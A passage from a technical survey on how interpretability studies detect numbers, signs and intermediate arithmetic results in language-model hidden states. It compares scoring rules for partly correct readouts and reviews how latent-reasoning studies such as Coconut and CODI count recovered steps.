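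For the digits 0 to 9 without ties, the figure is slightly higher: 70 of 90 problems, or 78%. For numbers up to 999, comparing only the hundreds digits gives about 95%, because the digits differ in 90% of pairs and guessing gets half of the rest right. Llama's 99.7% is higher, so its hidden states contained a finer comparison than the hundreds digits allow. The single-digit results are harder to interpret because there are only 90 different problems, each in five wordings, and a probe could memorise them if the same problem appeared in both the training and test sets.

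### Separating the sign from the order

A longer expression can separate the sign of an intermediate result from the order of the written numbers:

50 − 23 − 31 + 10 = 6, with intermediate results 27 and −4

50 − 23 − 25 + 10 = 12, with intermediate results 27 and 2

In both expressions, the third number lies between 23 and 50, so the four numbers rank in the same order, but the second intermediate result is negative in one and positive in the other. A researcher could build a test set in which each possible order has as many positive cases as negative ones. A probe that relied on the order alone would then score 50%.

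A linear probe could still succeed by adding and subtracting the sizes of the written numbers. This method fails for a product of two differences, such as (3 − 7) × (9 − 4) = −20, because the sign depends on whether the two brackets have the same sign. The four combinations of signs are equally common, and a linear probe with only separate information about each bracket can get at most three of them right. For example, the rule "positive only if both brackets are positive" fails when both are negative. A score clearly above 75% would mean that the network had already combined the brackets.

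Even that would show only that the model had worked out a sign. An intervention could test whether it had a signed number. If it did, flipping only the sign information for −4 in the first expression should change the final answer from 6 to 14, because the last step would become 4 + 10. Jobanputra and colleagues used only one-step problems and no interventions, so their study does not answer this question.

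### How small networks learn signs and digits

Sign and size can depend on each other. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained small networks from scratch to write a sign and then the digits. They derived an algorithm from the networks' internal structure. For each column, it computes both possible differences modulo 10 and uses the sign to select which one to write.

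In 325 − 329, the hundreds and tens digits match, and 5 is smaller than 9 in the units column, so the answer is negative. The answer's units digit would be (5 − 9) mod 10 = 6 with a plus sign and is (9 − 5) mod 10 = 4 with a minus sign, so the result is −004. If a network followed this algorithm but chose a plus sign by mistake, it would write +996, which also has the wrong size. The OLMo models' errors look different, so those models probably use another method.

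In a six-digit network, Quirke and colleagues kept only the parts they had identified as useful and replaced the activity of the rest with averages. The sign remained correct every time, but accuracy on whole answers fell to about half of its original level for positive results and 37% for negative ones. Restoring about ten missing parts brought it back to at least 94%. This is causal evidence that a network can lose the digits of a result and keep its sign, although it comes from one training run.

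Early versions of these networks also did worse on negative answers. When the two numbers were equal, they wrote −000000.

Networks can also learn the size of a number before its sign. Cai, Merz and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming the Bootstrap*, trained small networks to predict integer coefficients in a particle physics calculation, about half of them negative. After two rounds of training, the networks in the easier of two tests got 97% of the sizes right, but their signs were close to chance. By the tenth round, they also got 98% of the signs right. Counting only exact matches during the early stage would put accuracy near 50% and hide how much the networks had learned about size.

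Even then, the networks had learned something about signs. They usually gave the same sign to certain pairs of coefficients that must be equal, although that sign was right only about half the time. Networks that Cai and colleagues trained on signs alone still did no better than chance after 100 rounds. This suggests that learning the sizes helps networks learn the signs in this task. In subtraction, by contrast, comparing the operands is enough to find the sign.

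### Wrong signs inside longer solutions

Larger models also make pure sign errors when they write out their work. In *LinAlg-Bench* (2026), a set of 660 linear algebra problems, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote −2/11 for a matrix entry that should have been 2/11. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) report in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* that, across ten models, 270 of 1,156 failures on the benchmark began with a value that had the right size and the wrong sign.

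They looked at determinants of 4 × 4 matrices and at integration by parts. The signs of the terms in a determinant alternate according to position, which avoids the main problem with one-step subtraction, where the order of the two operands determines the sign. But these signs are operators between terms in a written solution, so they don't show how a model stores an unwritten negative number.

Agarwal and colleagues replayed each solution up to the token before the sign and used vocabulary projection to compare the scores of plus and minus at every layer. For wrong signs in determinants, the written sign's lead over the other sign peaked in the last quarter of the layers in 72% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. Four of the five models showed the same late pattern in a control with 48 plain subtractions. Using vocabulary projection only in the middle layers would therefore miss most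 signs, though a trained probe might find them in earlier layers.

In Llama 3.3 70B, subtracting a "minus" direction from the hidden states at the highest strength changed the wrong minus sign in 21 of 26 integration problems. It also changed 131 of 138 correct minus signs in determinants but none of 72 correct plus signs. The direction therefore encodes the minus sign itself rather than whether the sign is wrong. In Phi-4, the sign was just as easy to locate, but the same intervention changed only 6 of 173 wrong minus signs in determinants.

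Across the five models, a wrong minus was about twice as common as a wrong plus (1,037 cases to 491). The pretrained models in the subtraction study made the opposite mistake of leaving out minus signs, so that tendency isn't general to language models.

### How models represent negative numbers

Few studies have examined how language models represent negative numbers. An early one, *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (Wallace, Wang and colleagues, 2019), tested the vectors that two older models, ELMo and BERT, produce for written numbers from −50 to 50. Small networks trained on these vectors picked the largest of five numbers 96% of the time with ELMo and 94% with BERT, compared with 23% for random vectors.

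Linear probes for the value had a typical error of 2.9 with ELMo and 7.9 with BERT. If the vectors had contained only a number's absolute size and a separate mark for "negative", a linear probe could have done little better than predicting 25 for every positive number and −25 for every negative one, with a typical error of about 14. The lower errors suggest that both models placed numbers roughly along a signed scale. These results are for numbers written in the input, and neither model works like current language models.

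Many later studies exclude negative numbers by design. Zhu and colleagues predict log2(x), which is undefined for zero and negative numbers. Fu and colleagues test number tokens from 0 to 999. Kantamneni and Tegmark include a subtraction task, a − 23, but a ranges from 23 to 99, so the answer is never negative. Piskorz and colleagues include negative values, but their probe predicts a model's forecasts, not the results of a calculation.

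These studies don't establish how a model that uses periodic features would distinguish negative numbers from positive ones. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, which describes the addition mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B, gives the example of 17, whose positions on the circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 are 1, 2, 7 and 17. If the circles continue below zero, −17 has the positions 1, 3, 3 and 83, which are the same as those of 83. The model would then also need a sign or a rough size to tell −17 and 83 apart.

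A model might instead store −17 as a minus sign and the digits of 17. A circular probe trained on positive numbers could tell the two arrangements apart, because it would return a last digit of 3 if the circles continue below zero and 7 if the model stores the sign separately from the digits. Until someone runs this test, a readout of 3 for an intermediate result of −17 could be either a correct residue or a wrong digit.

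## Rules for scoring a partly right number

A readout with the right size and the wrong sign gets full credit under some scoring rules and none under others. The same is true of a rough size or a single correct digit. One invented solution is enough to show how much the step count depends on the rule. It has five steps:

23 × 17 = 391

391 + 607 = 998

998 − 1240 = −242

−242 × −3 = 726

726 + 112 = 838

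Suppose a researcher's readouts for the five results are 400, 1002, 242, 326 and 838. In the formulas below, t is the true result and r is the readout.

| True result t | Readout r | r − t | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 391 | 400 | 9 | 2.3% |
| 998 | 1002 | 4 | 0.4% |
| −242 | 242 | 484 | 200% |
| 726 | 326 | −400 | 55% |
| 838 | 838 | 0 | 0% |

The errors for 391 and 998 are typical of a size probe. The readout for −242 is missing its minus sign, and the readout for 726 has only the hundreds digit wrong.

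### Exact match and tolerance bands

Exact match gives credit only if r = t, so it counts one step, 838. A readout rarely passes by luck when results run into the hundreds. But size probes seldom round to exactly the right three-digit number, so they usually get no credit even when they come close. For results that aren't whole numbers, the scorer must also decide how precise the match needs to be, such as whether 0.33 counts as 1/3.

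An absolute band accepts a readout if

|r − t| ≤ d

for some fixed distance d. With d = 5 it counts two steps (998 and 838), and with d = 10 it also counts 391. A fixed distance treats small and large results very differently. For a true result of 4, d = 10 accepts everything from −6 to 14, while for 39,100 it demands a precision of 0.03%.

A relative band scales the distance to the result:

|r − t| ≤ p × |t|

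With p = 1% it counts 998 and 838, and with p = 5% it also counts 391. This rule scales the tolerance by the true result. *PEP 485* (Barker, 2015), the proposal behind Python's closeness test, instead scales it by the larger of the two numbers, so that swapping them never changes the outcome. The upper limit of a 5% band around 391 then rises from 410.6 to 411.6, which admits a readout of 411. Barker considers scaling by the known value more appropriate when comparing a computed value with a known one, which is what a step count does.

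A logarithmic band limits the ratio of the two numbers:

|log10(|r| / |t|)| ≤ w

Moodle's *Question Engine 2:Numerical tolerances*, which documents the grading code of a widely used teaching platform, calls this kind of band geometric and sets its ends at t / (1 + p) and t × (1 + p). At 5% it hardly differs from a relative band, since the lower end for 391 is 372.4 instead of 371.5. The difference matters when the band is wide. For a true result of 391, a relative band of 100% accepts every number from 0 to 782, while the matching geometric band allows a factor of 2 and accepts 196 to 782.

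With w = 0.5, or half a decade, the allowed factor is 3.16, so any readout from 124 to 1,236 passes when the correct value is 391. All five steps pass if the sign is ignored, and four pass if the sign must also be right.

A logarithm can't take a negative number, so a logarithmic rule has to handle the sign separately. The version 2.0 code that Moodle lists doesn't do this correctly. When the true answer is negative, the code swaps the upper and lower ends of the geometric band. If the true answer were −242, it would reject every response, including −242.

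When the true result is 0, a relative band has no width, and a logarithmic band cannot be computed because the ratio to 0 is undefined. Barker's function therefore also takes an absolute tolerance, which defaults to 0 because no single value suits every problem. The simplest solution for whole-number arithmetic is to require an exact match when the true result is 0.

For small integers, approximate scoring can be the same as exact scoring. A 5% band around any whole number below 20 extends less than 1 in each direction, so the only whole-number readout that passes is the exact one.

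Rounding can make exact match more lenient than a 5% band. Suppose the true result is 4 and a size probe outputs 4.3. Rounded to a whole number, the output matches exactly, but unrounded it is 7.5% too high and fails the 5% band. This can happen for any result below 10, so a study should state whether it rounds before or after applying the rule.

### Sign and order-of-magnitude buckets

The sign rule counts a step as correct if r and t have the same sign, with zero as a third class. Four of the five steps pass, and only −242 fails. All five readouts are positive, so a probe that always returned "positive" would have scored the same.

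An order-of-magnitude bucket groups numbers by their exponent, as in the two-part probe of Piskorz and colleagues. A readout passes if

floor(log10 |r|) = floor(log10 |t|)

where floor means rounding down. For whole numbers other than zero, this is the same as having the right number of digits. The rule counts four steps, or three if the sign must be right.

Scoring by bucket rejects only the step that reads 998, which is the most accurate readout apart from the exact one. The numbers 998 and 1002 differ by 0.4% but fall in different buckets, while 101 and 998 share a bucket although one is almost ten times the other. Accepting any readout within half a decade (a factor of about 3.2) of the true result avoids this problem, because the accepted range is centred on that result.

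Bucket edges also depend on the unit. If the 998 and 1002 in the example are seconds, they convert to 16.6 and 16.7 minutes and share a bucket. A logarithmic band gives the same score in either unit. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) makes the same point about inches and miles, and proposes a logarithmic rule for scoring forecasts. It recommends the rule for questions where the main task is to find the order of magnitude and the answer is not obvious in advance. By that standard, the rule would suit a step count only if the problems made the size of each result hard to guess.

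A reference that records only the bucket creates a different problem. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested language models on Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They measured the error as

e = log10 r − log10 t

and called an answer correct to the order of magnitude if e was between −0.5 and 0.5. In one of their question sets, the answer key contains only the power of ten, so an answer of 726 would appear as 100. As they point out, an exactly right estimate then has an error between 0 and 1.

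For 726 the error is 0.86, which is outside the half-decade limit. With such a key for the five-step solution, five perfect readouts would get credit for only one step under the half-decade rule with the sign ignored, because only 242 is less than 3.16 times its power of ten. A step count that combines a logarithmic band with bucketed reference values would reject many correct readouts in the same way.

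### Digit scores

A last-digit score gives credit if a number's last digit is correct, so −242, 726 and 838 all count. It ignores size, so 1 and 9,991 would both get credit when the correct number is 391.

The rule needs a convention for negative results, because −242 ends in 2 but has a remainder of 8 modulo 10. A researcher who scores readouts by their remainders would compare 8 with 2, reject −242 and count two steps instead of three.

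A leading-digit score compares only the first digits and, if the sign is ignored, counts −242 and 838 as correct. It rejects 400 and 1002, even though they are close to the true values, because the true values start with 3 and 9. It would accept 3 or 39,000 for 391, so it can't measure size without a check on the number of digits.

A per-digit score averages over all positions:

score = (number of positions where the digits match) / (number of digits in t)

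With the sign ignored, the five steps score 0, 0, 1, 0.67 and 1, for a total of 2.67. The readout 1002 scores 0 because none of its last three digits matches 998. Digit scores also change abruptly wherever a small change in size changes several digits at once.

Numbers of different lengths have to be aligned before their digits can be compared. *Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a test of basic number skills in language models, aligns whole numbers from the last digit and decimals from the decimal point, and counts missing digits as errors. If the correct number is 391, a readout of 91 gets two of three digits right, while 39 gets none. Aligning from the first digit would reverse the two scores.

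The paper's example compares an output of 425.925535321 with a true value of 31415.92653582. Two of the five digits before the decimal point match, and six of the eight after it, which gives a digit score of 8/13, or 0.62. The extra decimal digit in the output doesn't lower this score and counts only toward a separate measure, the difference in length, which is 3 here (two digits missing before the point and one extra after it). Under the same convention, an output of 1391 would get a perfect digit score for a true value of 391, so the length difference has to be reported alongside the digit score.

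Edit distance avoids fixed alignment. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems* (2024) converts it into a similarity between 0 and 1:

similarity = (max(m, n) − edit distance) / max(m, n)

where m and n are the lengths of the two strings. Treating the minus sign as a character, the five steps score 0, 0, 0.75, 0.67 and 1, or 2.42 in total. The flexibility has a price, since 3910 is one deletion away from 391 and scores 0.75 although it is ten times too large. A digit score aligned from the right gives it 0.

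Digit scores and edit distance also treat all positions alike. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to edit distance for arithmetic for this reason. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and an answer of 2724 is wrong by 7,000 but differs by only one substitution. The readout of 326 for 726 is the same kind of error. It is good evidence that the hidden state holds the last two digits of 726 but poor evidence that it holds the number's size, so whether it deserves two-thirds credit for the step depends on which the researcher is looking for.

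### Equal counts for different steps

The table applies the rules to all five readouts. Unless a row mentions the sign, the bucket, half-decade and digit rules ignore it.

| Rule | 391 read as 400 | 998 read as 1002 | −242 read as 242 | 726 read as 326 | 838 read as 838 | Step count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% band | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Leading digit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
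| Per-digit average | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 2.67 |
| 5% band | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Last digit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Magnitude bucket and sign | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Sign alone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Magnitude bucket | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Half a decade and sign | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Half a decade | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The same readouts give counts from one to five, depending on the rule. Two rules can also give the same count while accepting different steps. A 5% band and the last-digit rule both accept three steps, but the only one they share is 838, which exact match also accepts. If one study reported that a model's hidden states contain 60% of the steps under a 5% band, and another reported 60% for a different model under a last-digit rule, the two models might have almost nothing in common.

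Only 838 counts if a value must both fall within the 5% band and have the right last digit, but all five steps count if either is enough. A study that credits a step when any of several probes succeeds is using the more lenient "either" rule, even if each probe's own test is strict.

### Scores in bits

Information theory gives the rules a common scale. If all candidates for a result are equally likely, a correct clue that reduces their number from N to M is worth

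log2(N / M) bits

The result can be any whole number from 1 to 999, so knowing it exactly provides log2(999), or about 10, bits of information. If the true result is 391, knowing it to within 5% leaves the 39 numbers from 372 to 410, which provides 4.7 bits. Also knowing the last digit leaves only 381, 391 and 401, for a total of 8.4 bits.

The next table averages this over all results from 1 to 999, assuming that each clue is correct and each band is centred on the true result. In the middle column, every result is equally likely. In the right-hand column, the probability of a result n is proportional to 1/n (a log-uniform distribution), so results with one, two and three digits are about equally common.

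| What the readout gets right | Uniform results | Log-uniform results |
|---|---|---|
| Exact number | 10.0 bits | 7.5 bits |
| Within 1% | 7.0 bits | 6.7 bits |
| Within 5% | 4.8 bits | 5.5 bits |
| Last digit | 3.3 bits | 3.2 bits |
| Leading digit | 3.2 bits | 2.8 bits |
| Within half a decade | 0.7 bits | 1.8 bits |
| Digit count (magnitude bucket) | 0.5 bits | 1.6 bits |

When results are spread evenly up to 999, the digit count gives little information because 90% of them have three digits. It gives three times as much when short results are as common as long ones. The information in the last digit is about the same in both cases.

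The sign adds 1 bit if positive and negative results are equally common. If 90% of the results are positive, it adds only 0.47 bits on average.

Weighting passes by these values changes how the rules compare. Five passes under the half-decade rule total less than 4 bits for uniform results, while the single pass under exact match gives 10. The 5% band and the last-digit rule each passed three steps, but those passes total about 14 bits under the 5% band and 10 under the last-digit rule.

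A probe that outputs probabilities can be scored in bits directly. For one result, the score is

log2(q(t) / b(t))

where q(t) is the probability that the probe gives to the true value and b(t) is the probability it has under a baseline that doesn't use the hidden state. If a last-digit probe gives the correct digit a probability of 0.8 and the baseline is 0.1, the gain is 3 bits. The score can also be negative. A sign probe that gives the correct sign only 1% when the baseline is 50% loses 5.6 bits, which would cancel the gains from at least five correct answers. This penalises overconfident probes, but a few bad errors can dominate an average.

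The choice of baseline matters, because a hidden state may repeat information that is available elsewhere. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, compare two ways to take this into account. The usual one, baselined probing, trains one probe on the hidden state and one on the baseline information, then subtracts:

performance(hidden state) − performance(baseline)

Conditional probing gives the first probe both sources:

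performance(baseline and hidden state) − performance(baseline)

Baselined and conditional probing can give scores with opposite signs. Suppose the baseline places 391 within 5% and the hidden state contains only its last digit. The baseline provides 4.7 bits and the last digit 3.3, so baselined probing gives −1.4 bits, as if the hidden state added nothing. Conditional probing measures the reduction from 39 candidates to three, a gain of 3.7 bits. When rough size and exact digits are stored separately, only conditional probing measures what each part adds.

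Hewitt and colleagues tested baselined and conditional probing on grammar rather than numbers. In the language model RoBERTa, baselined probing suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the word itself fades, while what depends on context lasts into deeper layers.

These rules measure information relative to a family of probes, such as all linear ones. An absolute measure would be useless for calculations because the prompt "23 × 17" already determines 391, so a hidden state with copies of 23 and 17 contains all the information about the product. A linear probe can't multiply, so if it recovers more of the product from a hidden state than from the two factors, the model has at least made the product easier to read. Any reported score must therefore specify the family of probes.

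Scoring in bits has two practical drawbacks. It requires choosing a distribution over possible results, and the table shows how much this choice matters. It also has no natural pass mark. A researcher can report the share of the available bits recovered, so that recovering only the last digit of a three-digit result counts as about a third of a step. But a total of two steps could then mean two complete results or six last digits.

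### Precedents from grading written answers

Benchmark designers and examiners have long had to decide how much credit to give a nearly right number. Their rules are only precedents for scoring probe readouts, because a written answer is the model's final choice of one number, while an error in a readout may come from either the model or the probe.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona et al., 2025), a benchmark of 1,000 factual questions, sets a separate margin for each numeric question. Counts up to 50 and inherently exact quantities must match exactly, most values from 51 to 10,000 may be off by about 1%, and larger ones by about 5%. The earlier rule required every answer to match the reference to its last significant figure. For example, the reference answer for the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 is 8,282, and the accepted range is now 8,199 to 8,365, so an answer of 8,333 changed from wrong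 to right. On the 1,073 questions that remained at that stage of the benchmark's construction, the new ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5% to 58.4%.

Under these margins, all five results in the invented solution would get a 1% band, which gives a count of two. But the reasons for the margins don't apply to step counts. Sources disagree about the length of a cycle race or the population of a city, and a reader can usually accept a close figure. Nobody disputes the value of 23 × 17, so a margin in a step count has to reflect the limits of the probe or the needs of the calculation.

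A single relative tolerance is simpler, but its width needs justification. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) accepts answers within 5% of the reference value. If the reference is 0, it accepts anything from −0.05 to 0.05. A problem with several parts passes only if every part does.

Ran and colleagues tested their choice of tolerance by grading the same answers to 670 questions at 5%, 10% and 20%. Across six models, going from 5% to 20% raised accuracy by only 1.9 to 3.4 percentage points. GPT-5.5 had the largest increase, from 49.6% to 53.0%. They therefore describe 5% as lying on a plateau. Most answers were either very close or far off, as expected when a program applies either the right formula or a wrong one.

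Size probes are unlikely to have such a plateau. With normally distributed log errors and a median error of 19%, about 15% of readouts would fall within 5% of the true result, 30% within 10%, and 56% within 20%. The step count would nearly double each time the band doubled. For a probe with a median error of 2.3%, the count would rise steeply at narrower bands, with 23% of readouts within 1% and 86% within 5%. The check by Ran and colleagues is worth repeating because it shows whether there is a plateau. If the count keeps rising as the band widens, any single figure mainly reflects the width the researcher chose.

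Fermi questions call for wider margins, because even the reference answers are estimates. *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (2021), which introduced a set of such questions for AI systems, adapted a rule from Science Olympiad contests:

score = max(0, 1 − |log10(r / t)| / 3)

An answer loses a third of a point for each factor of ten it is off by, down to 0 at a factor of 1,000. Contestants get full marks for any answer in the right order of magnitude, but the formula gives them only for an exact match, so an estimate of 200 for a true value of 391 scores 0.90. *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task* (2025) uses the same formula but wrongly describes it as giving full marks for any answer in the right order of magnitude.

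If the sign is ignored, the five readouts score a total of 4.88 under this rule. Even a readout of 326 for a correct value of 726 loses only 0.12, so the rule hardly distinguishes a calculation from a guess for three-digit results. It can separate good from bad estimates when answers are often off by factors of 100 or more, as 30% to 63% of answers to these questions were in the tests by Fortuna and Bertalanič.

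All the partial scores so far give credit in proportion to some measure of closeness. Vietnam's national high school exam does not. In one part of it, each question has four true-or-false statements, and getting 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of them right earns 0, 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 or 1.00 points. This scale is convex: each additional correct statement is worth more than the one before. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap*, graded eight language models by this scheme and calculated how much less it paid than proportional credit:

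shortfall = average of (0.25 × a − points for a correct statements)

The shortfall ranged from 0.020 to 0.159 points per question, depending on both the number of errors and how they were spread across questions. On the 2026 biology exam, Qwen3.5-27B got 3, 2, 3 and 3 statements right on the four questions, 11 in total, and earned 1.75 points. A fixed pattern of answers, chosen without reading the questions, also got 11 right (2, 4, 1 and 4) but earned 2.35 points because two questions were entirely correct.

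A signed three-digit number also has four parts, so the scale can be tried on the invented solution:

| Result | Parts right (sign and three digits) | Proportional credit | Convex credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 391 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 998 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| −242 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 726 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 838 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 3.00 | 2.20 |

Convex credit reduces the reward for parts that are easy to guess, such as a positive sign, but doesn't eliminate it. On the exam, someone who tosses a coin for each statement can expect 0.306 points per question, more than the 0.25 from guessing on a four-option question worth one point. Convex credit also doesn't correct a poor choice of parts. The answer 998 is off by only 0.4%, but it still earns almost nothing because the parts are digits.

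### When to use graded credit and when exact match

The best argument for graded credit is that exact match can hide gradual improvement and then make it look sudden. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) gives the relation for an answer with k parts. If each part is right with probability s, independently of the others, the average graded score is s, but the probability of an exact match is

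s^k

If a probe's accuracy on each digit rises from 60% at one layer to 80% at a later one, and digit errors are independent, exact match rises from 22% to 51% for three-digit results. For ten-digit results, it rises from 0.6% to 11%, so the number seems to be absent at the earlier layer. Real digit errors aren't independent, since a single carry can change several digits, but exact match still tends to be lower for longer numbers.

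Schaeffer and colleagues proposed in 2023 that some abilities only seem to appear suddenly in larger models because exact match is a discontinuous measure. Barez and colleagues, who recount this proposal, conclude that it explains some of the reported jumps but not all, because others have found sharp changes in continuous measures and in internal representations during training. For a step count, a sudden rise between two layers should therefore also appear in a graded score or in bits before anyone concludes that the model computed the result there.

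One argument for exact match is that users tend to want the correct answer rather than a close one. *Red Teaming for Large Language Models At Scale* (2024), which tests models on arithmetic, treats accuracy as its most important measure for this reason. It also reports edit distance, because models may infer the first and last digits from their training data and invent the middle ones. Per-digit scores therefore call for caution, since they could give credit for digits that the model did not calculate.

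Graded scores can also predict exact scores poorly. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that, on a word-unscrambling task, edit distance barely separated easy from hard questions and was only weakly related to exact match. A near miss in that task has no numerical meaning, so the result is weaker evidence about tolerance bands than about edit distance.

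In a multi-step solution, the next step usually needs the exact number. The last step of the example adds 112 to 726 to get 838. If the model had used 326, it would have reached 438. So either the probe misread the hidden state, the model had the missing digit somewhere else, or it reached 838 by another route. Giving the step two-thirds of a point doesn't distinguish between these cases.

The scoring rule should depend on the question being studied. Exact match can test whether the hidden states contain the numbers in a form that could produce the exact final answer, provided the probe can return exact numbers. When only a size probe is available, exact match mostly tests the probe, while a 5% band tests only whether the model has a good estimate. For tracing how a number develops across layers, separate scores for sign, size and last digit are more useful than a single total because they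 show which part becomes readable first.

Sometimes the acceptable error depends on the next step of the calculation. If that step only checks whether 391 is more than 300, any readout above 300, such as 400, is as good as the exact value. If the next step rounds down, as with carry potentials, a tiny error can change the result when the value is just below a whole number. A fixed tolerance would reject harmless errors in the first case and accept a harmful one in the second.

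## How published studies decide that a step is present

Latent reasoning models leave no written steps to check, because they feed each final hidden state back in as input instead of turning it into a token. Each of these states is called a latent thought. After a fixed number of latent thoughts, usually six, a marker ends the latent phase and the model writes its answer.

Most work on step counts uses two training methods, Coconut and CODI. Coconut starts with a model that writes out its steps and replaces them with latent thoughts in stages, until no written steps remain. CODI trains one model on two tasks at once, answering after a written solution and answering after latent thoughts. It also pulls the hidden states just before the answer in the second task towards those in the first. CODI sets no target for the latent thoughts, so they don't have to contain the numbers in the reference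 solution.

A latent thought is a final-layer state, so vocabulary projection applies the same operation to it that the model uses when producing a token. Projection is therefore a more natural tool here than in the middle layers of an ordinary model.

### Top-five matching

The test in *CODI* uses only problems that the model answered correctly. It projects the latent thoughts and counts an intermediate result as a match if it is among the top five tokens. The match rate was 97.1% for problems with one step, 83.9% for two and 75.0% for three.

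It is unclear from the description whether all three results in a three-step problem must match. If they must, and the matches are independent, 75.0% per problem corresponds to about 91% per result. Most of the decline would then come from having more results to find.

CODI solved 43.7% of the GSM8K test problems with GPT-2 and 55.6% with a small Llama model, so leaving out wrong answers removes about half of the problems. The match rates also have no chance baseline. Six latent thoughts with five tokens each give up to 30 candidates, and school arithmetic has many small results that could match one of them by chance.

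In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2 to write CODI's decoded results, such as 20, 7 and 27, as its reasoning. It solved 34.0% of the problems, compared with 43.7% for CODI. The latent thoughts may therefore contain information that the projection's top tokens don't capture, though CODI's additional training on written solutions could also explain the difference.

The top-five rule misses a sign, a size class, or a last digit stored without the rest of the number. It appears to require the exact number, but a rough size can be enough to pass when results are small, as can happen with any ranked list.

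### Searching for a whole solution

Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained or obtained four models, using Coconut and CODI with GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B. They projected every latent thought, kept the top ten tokens, and searched backwards for a complete reference solution to each of 1,194 problems.

For the Carmen problem's solution (10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70), the search first looks for 70 at the answer position, then for 30 and 40 at earlier positions, and then for the numbers that produce them at positions earlier still. The search skips operators because these models rarely project them. If any required number is missing, the search rejects the whole solution.

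The strictest form of the search requires the projected tokens to include the numbers given in the question, here 10, 3, 5 and 8, as well as the calculated results. A looser form takes the given numbers directly from the question.

For correctly answered problems, the Coconut model based on GPT-2 gave these results:

| What the search accepts | Solutions found |
|---|---|
| The original reference solution only | 54% |
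| Other valid solutions as well | 65% |
| Other valid solutions, with operands taken from the question | 93% |

Allowing operands from the question raised the other three models' rates even more, from 8–17% to 65–71%. Their hidden states usually projected to the intermediate results but not to the operands given in the question. The rates rose by at least 48 percentage points without any change in the hidden states or in how accurate a calculated number had to be.

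To check for lucky matches, Dilgren and Wiegreffe also searched the ten-token lists for solutions to other problems with the same number of steps. They found one only 2% to 8% of the time, even when they tried five random solutions per problem and allowed operands to come from the question. The lists are therefore too short to contain an arbitrary solution very often.

The search sometimes finds reference solutions that the model didn't follow. In one problem, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the model has to find how much she started with. The reference solution is 5 × 8 = 40, 100 − 40 = 60. The Coconut model answered 140, apparently by adding the 40, but 60 was sixth in the list at the answer position, so the search found the complete solution. Across the four models, the search found a reference solution for 24% to 36% of wrong answers.

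Longer solutions were harder to find. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the rate fell from 99% for two-step solutions to 38% for five-step ones. When the answer is correct, the last result is already known, so the search must find one intermediate result in a two-step solution and four in a five-step one. If it found each one independently, 38% would correspond to about 79% per result. The all-or-nothing rule therefore explains much of the decline, but individual results also became harder to find.

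### Exact matches that aren't exact

Vocabulary projection returns single tokens, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe need a rule for numbers that span several tokens. They count a number as present if its first non-zero integer token appears. A projected 5 counts as 0.5, though it is ten times too large. If the tokenizer splits numbers from the left into tokens of up to three digits, 1,500 becomes 150 and 0, and a projected 150 would count as 1,500. If the minus sign has its own token, a projected 242 would count as −242.

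The search gives full credit to some readouts with the right leading digits but the wrong size or sign when a number takes more than one token, but gives no credit for the same kind of error on single-token numbers. One problem has the steps 2 × 3 = 6, 3 × 5 = 15, 6 + 15 = 21 and 21 × 4 = 84. The model answered 84, but 21 was missing from the lists, while 210 and 2100 both appeared at the last latent thought. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model may have stored 21 in a form that projection shows incorrectly, or calculated (6 + 15) × 4 without a separate 21. Matching the leading digits would find the step, but a tolerance band or an order-of-magnitude bucket would not.

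The near misses in the Carmen lists, such as 300 ranked below 30, 44 below 40 and 370 below 70, don't affect the count, because the correct number is at the top of each list. This one example can't show how often lists contain near misses when the correct number is absent.

### Ranked lists as tolerance bands

A top-ten rule sets a tolerance on rank, but it can also act as a tolerance on value. If a latent thought contains only a rough size, and the projection ranks numbers by how close they are to it, the ten highest tokens are the ten nearest whole numbers. The rule then has an absolute tolerance of about 5 on either side, and a top-five rule has one of about 2.5.

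The next table gives the chance that the true result is in the list. It assumes normally distributed log errors with the two median errors measured by Yuchi and colleagues, and lists that contain only numbers:

| True result | Top five, 2.3% error | Top ten, 2.3% error | Top five, 19% error | Top ten, 19% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | over 99% | over 99% | 97% | over 99% |
| 40 | 94% | over 99% | 19% | 37% |
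| 400 | 15% | 29% | 2% | 4% |

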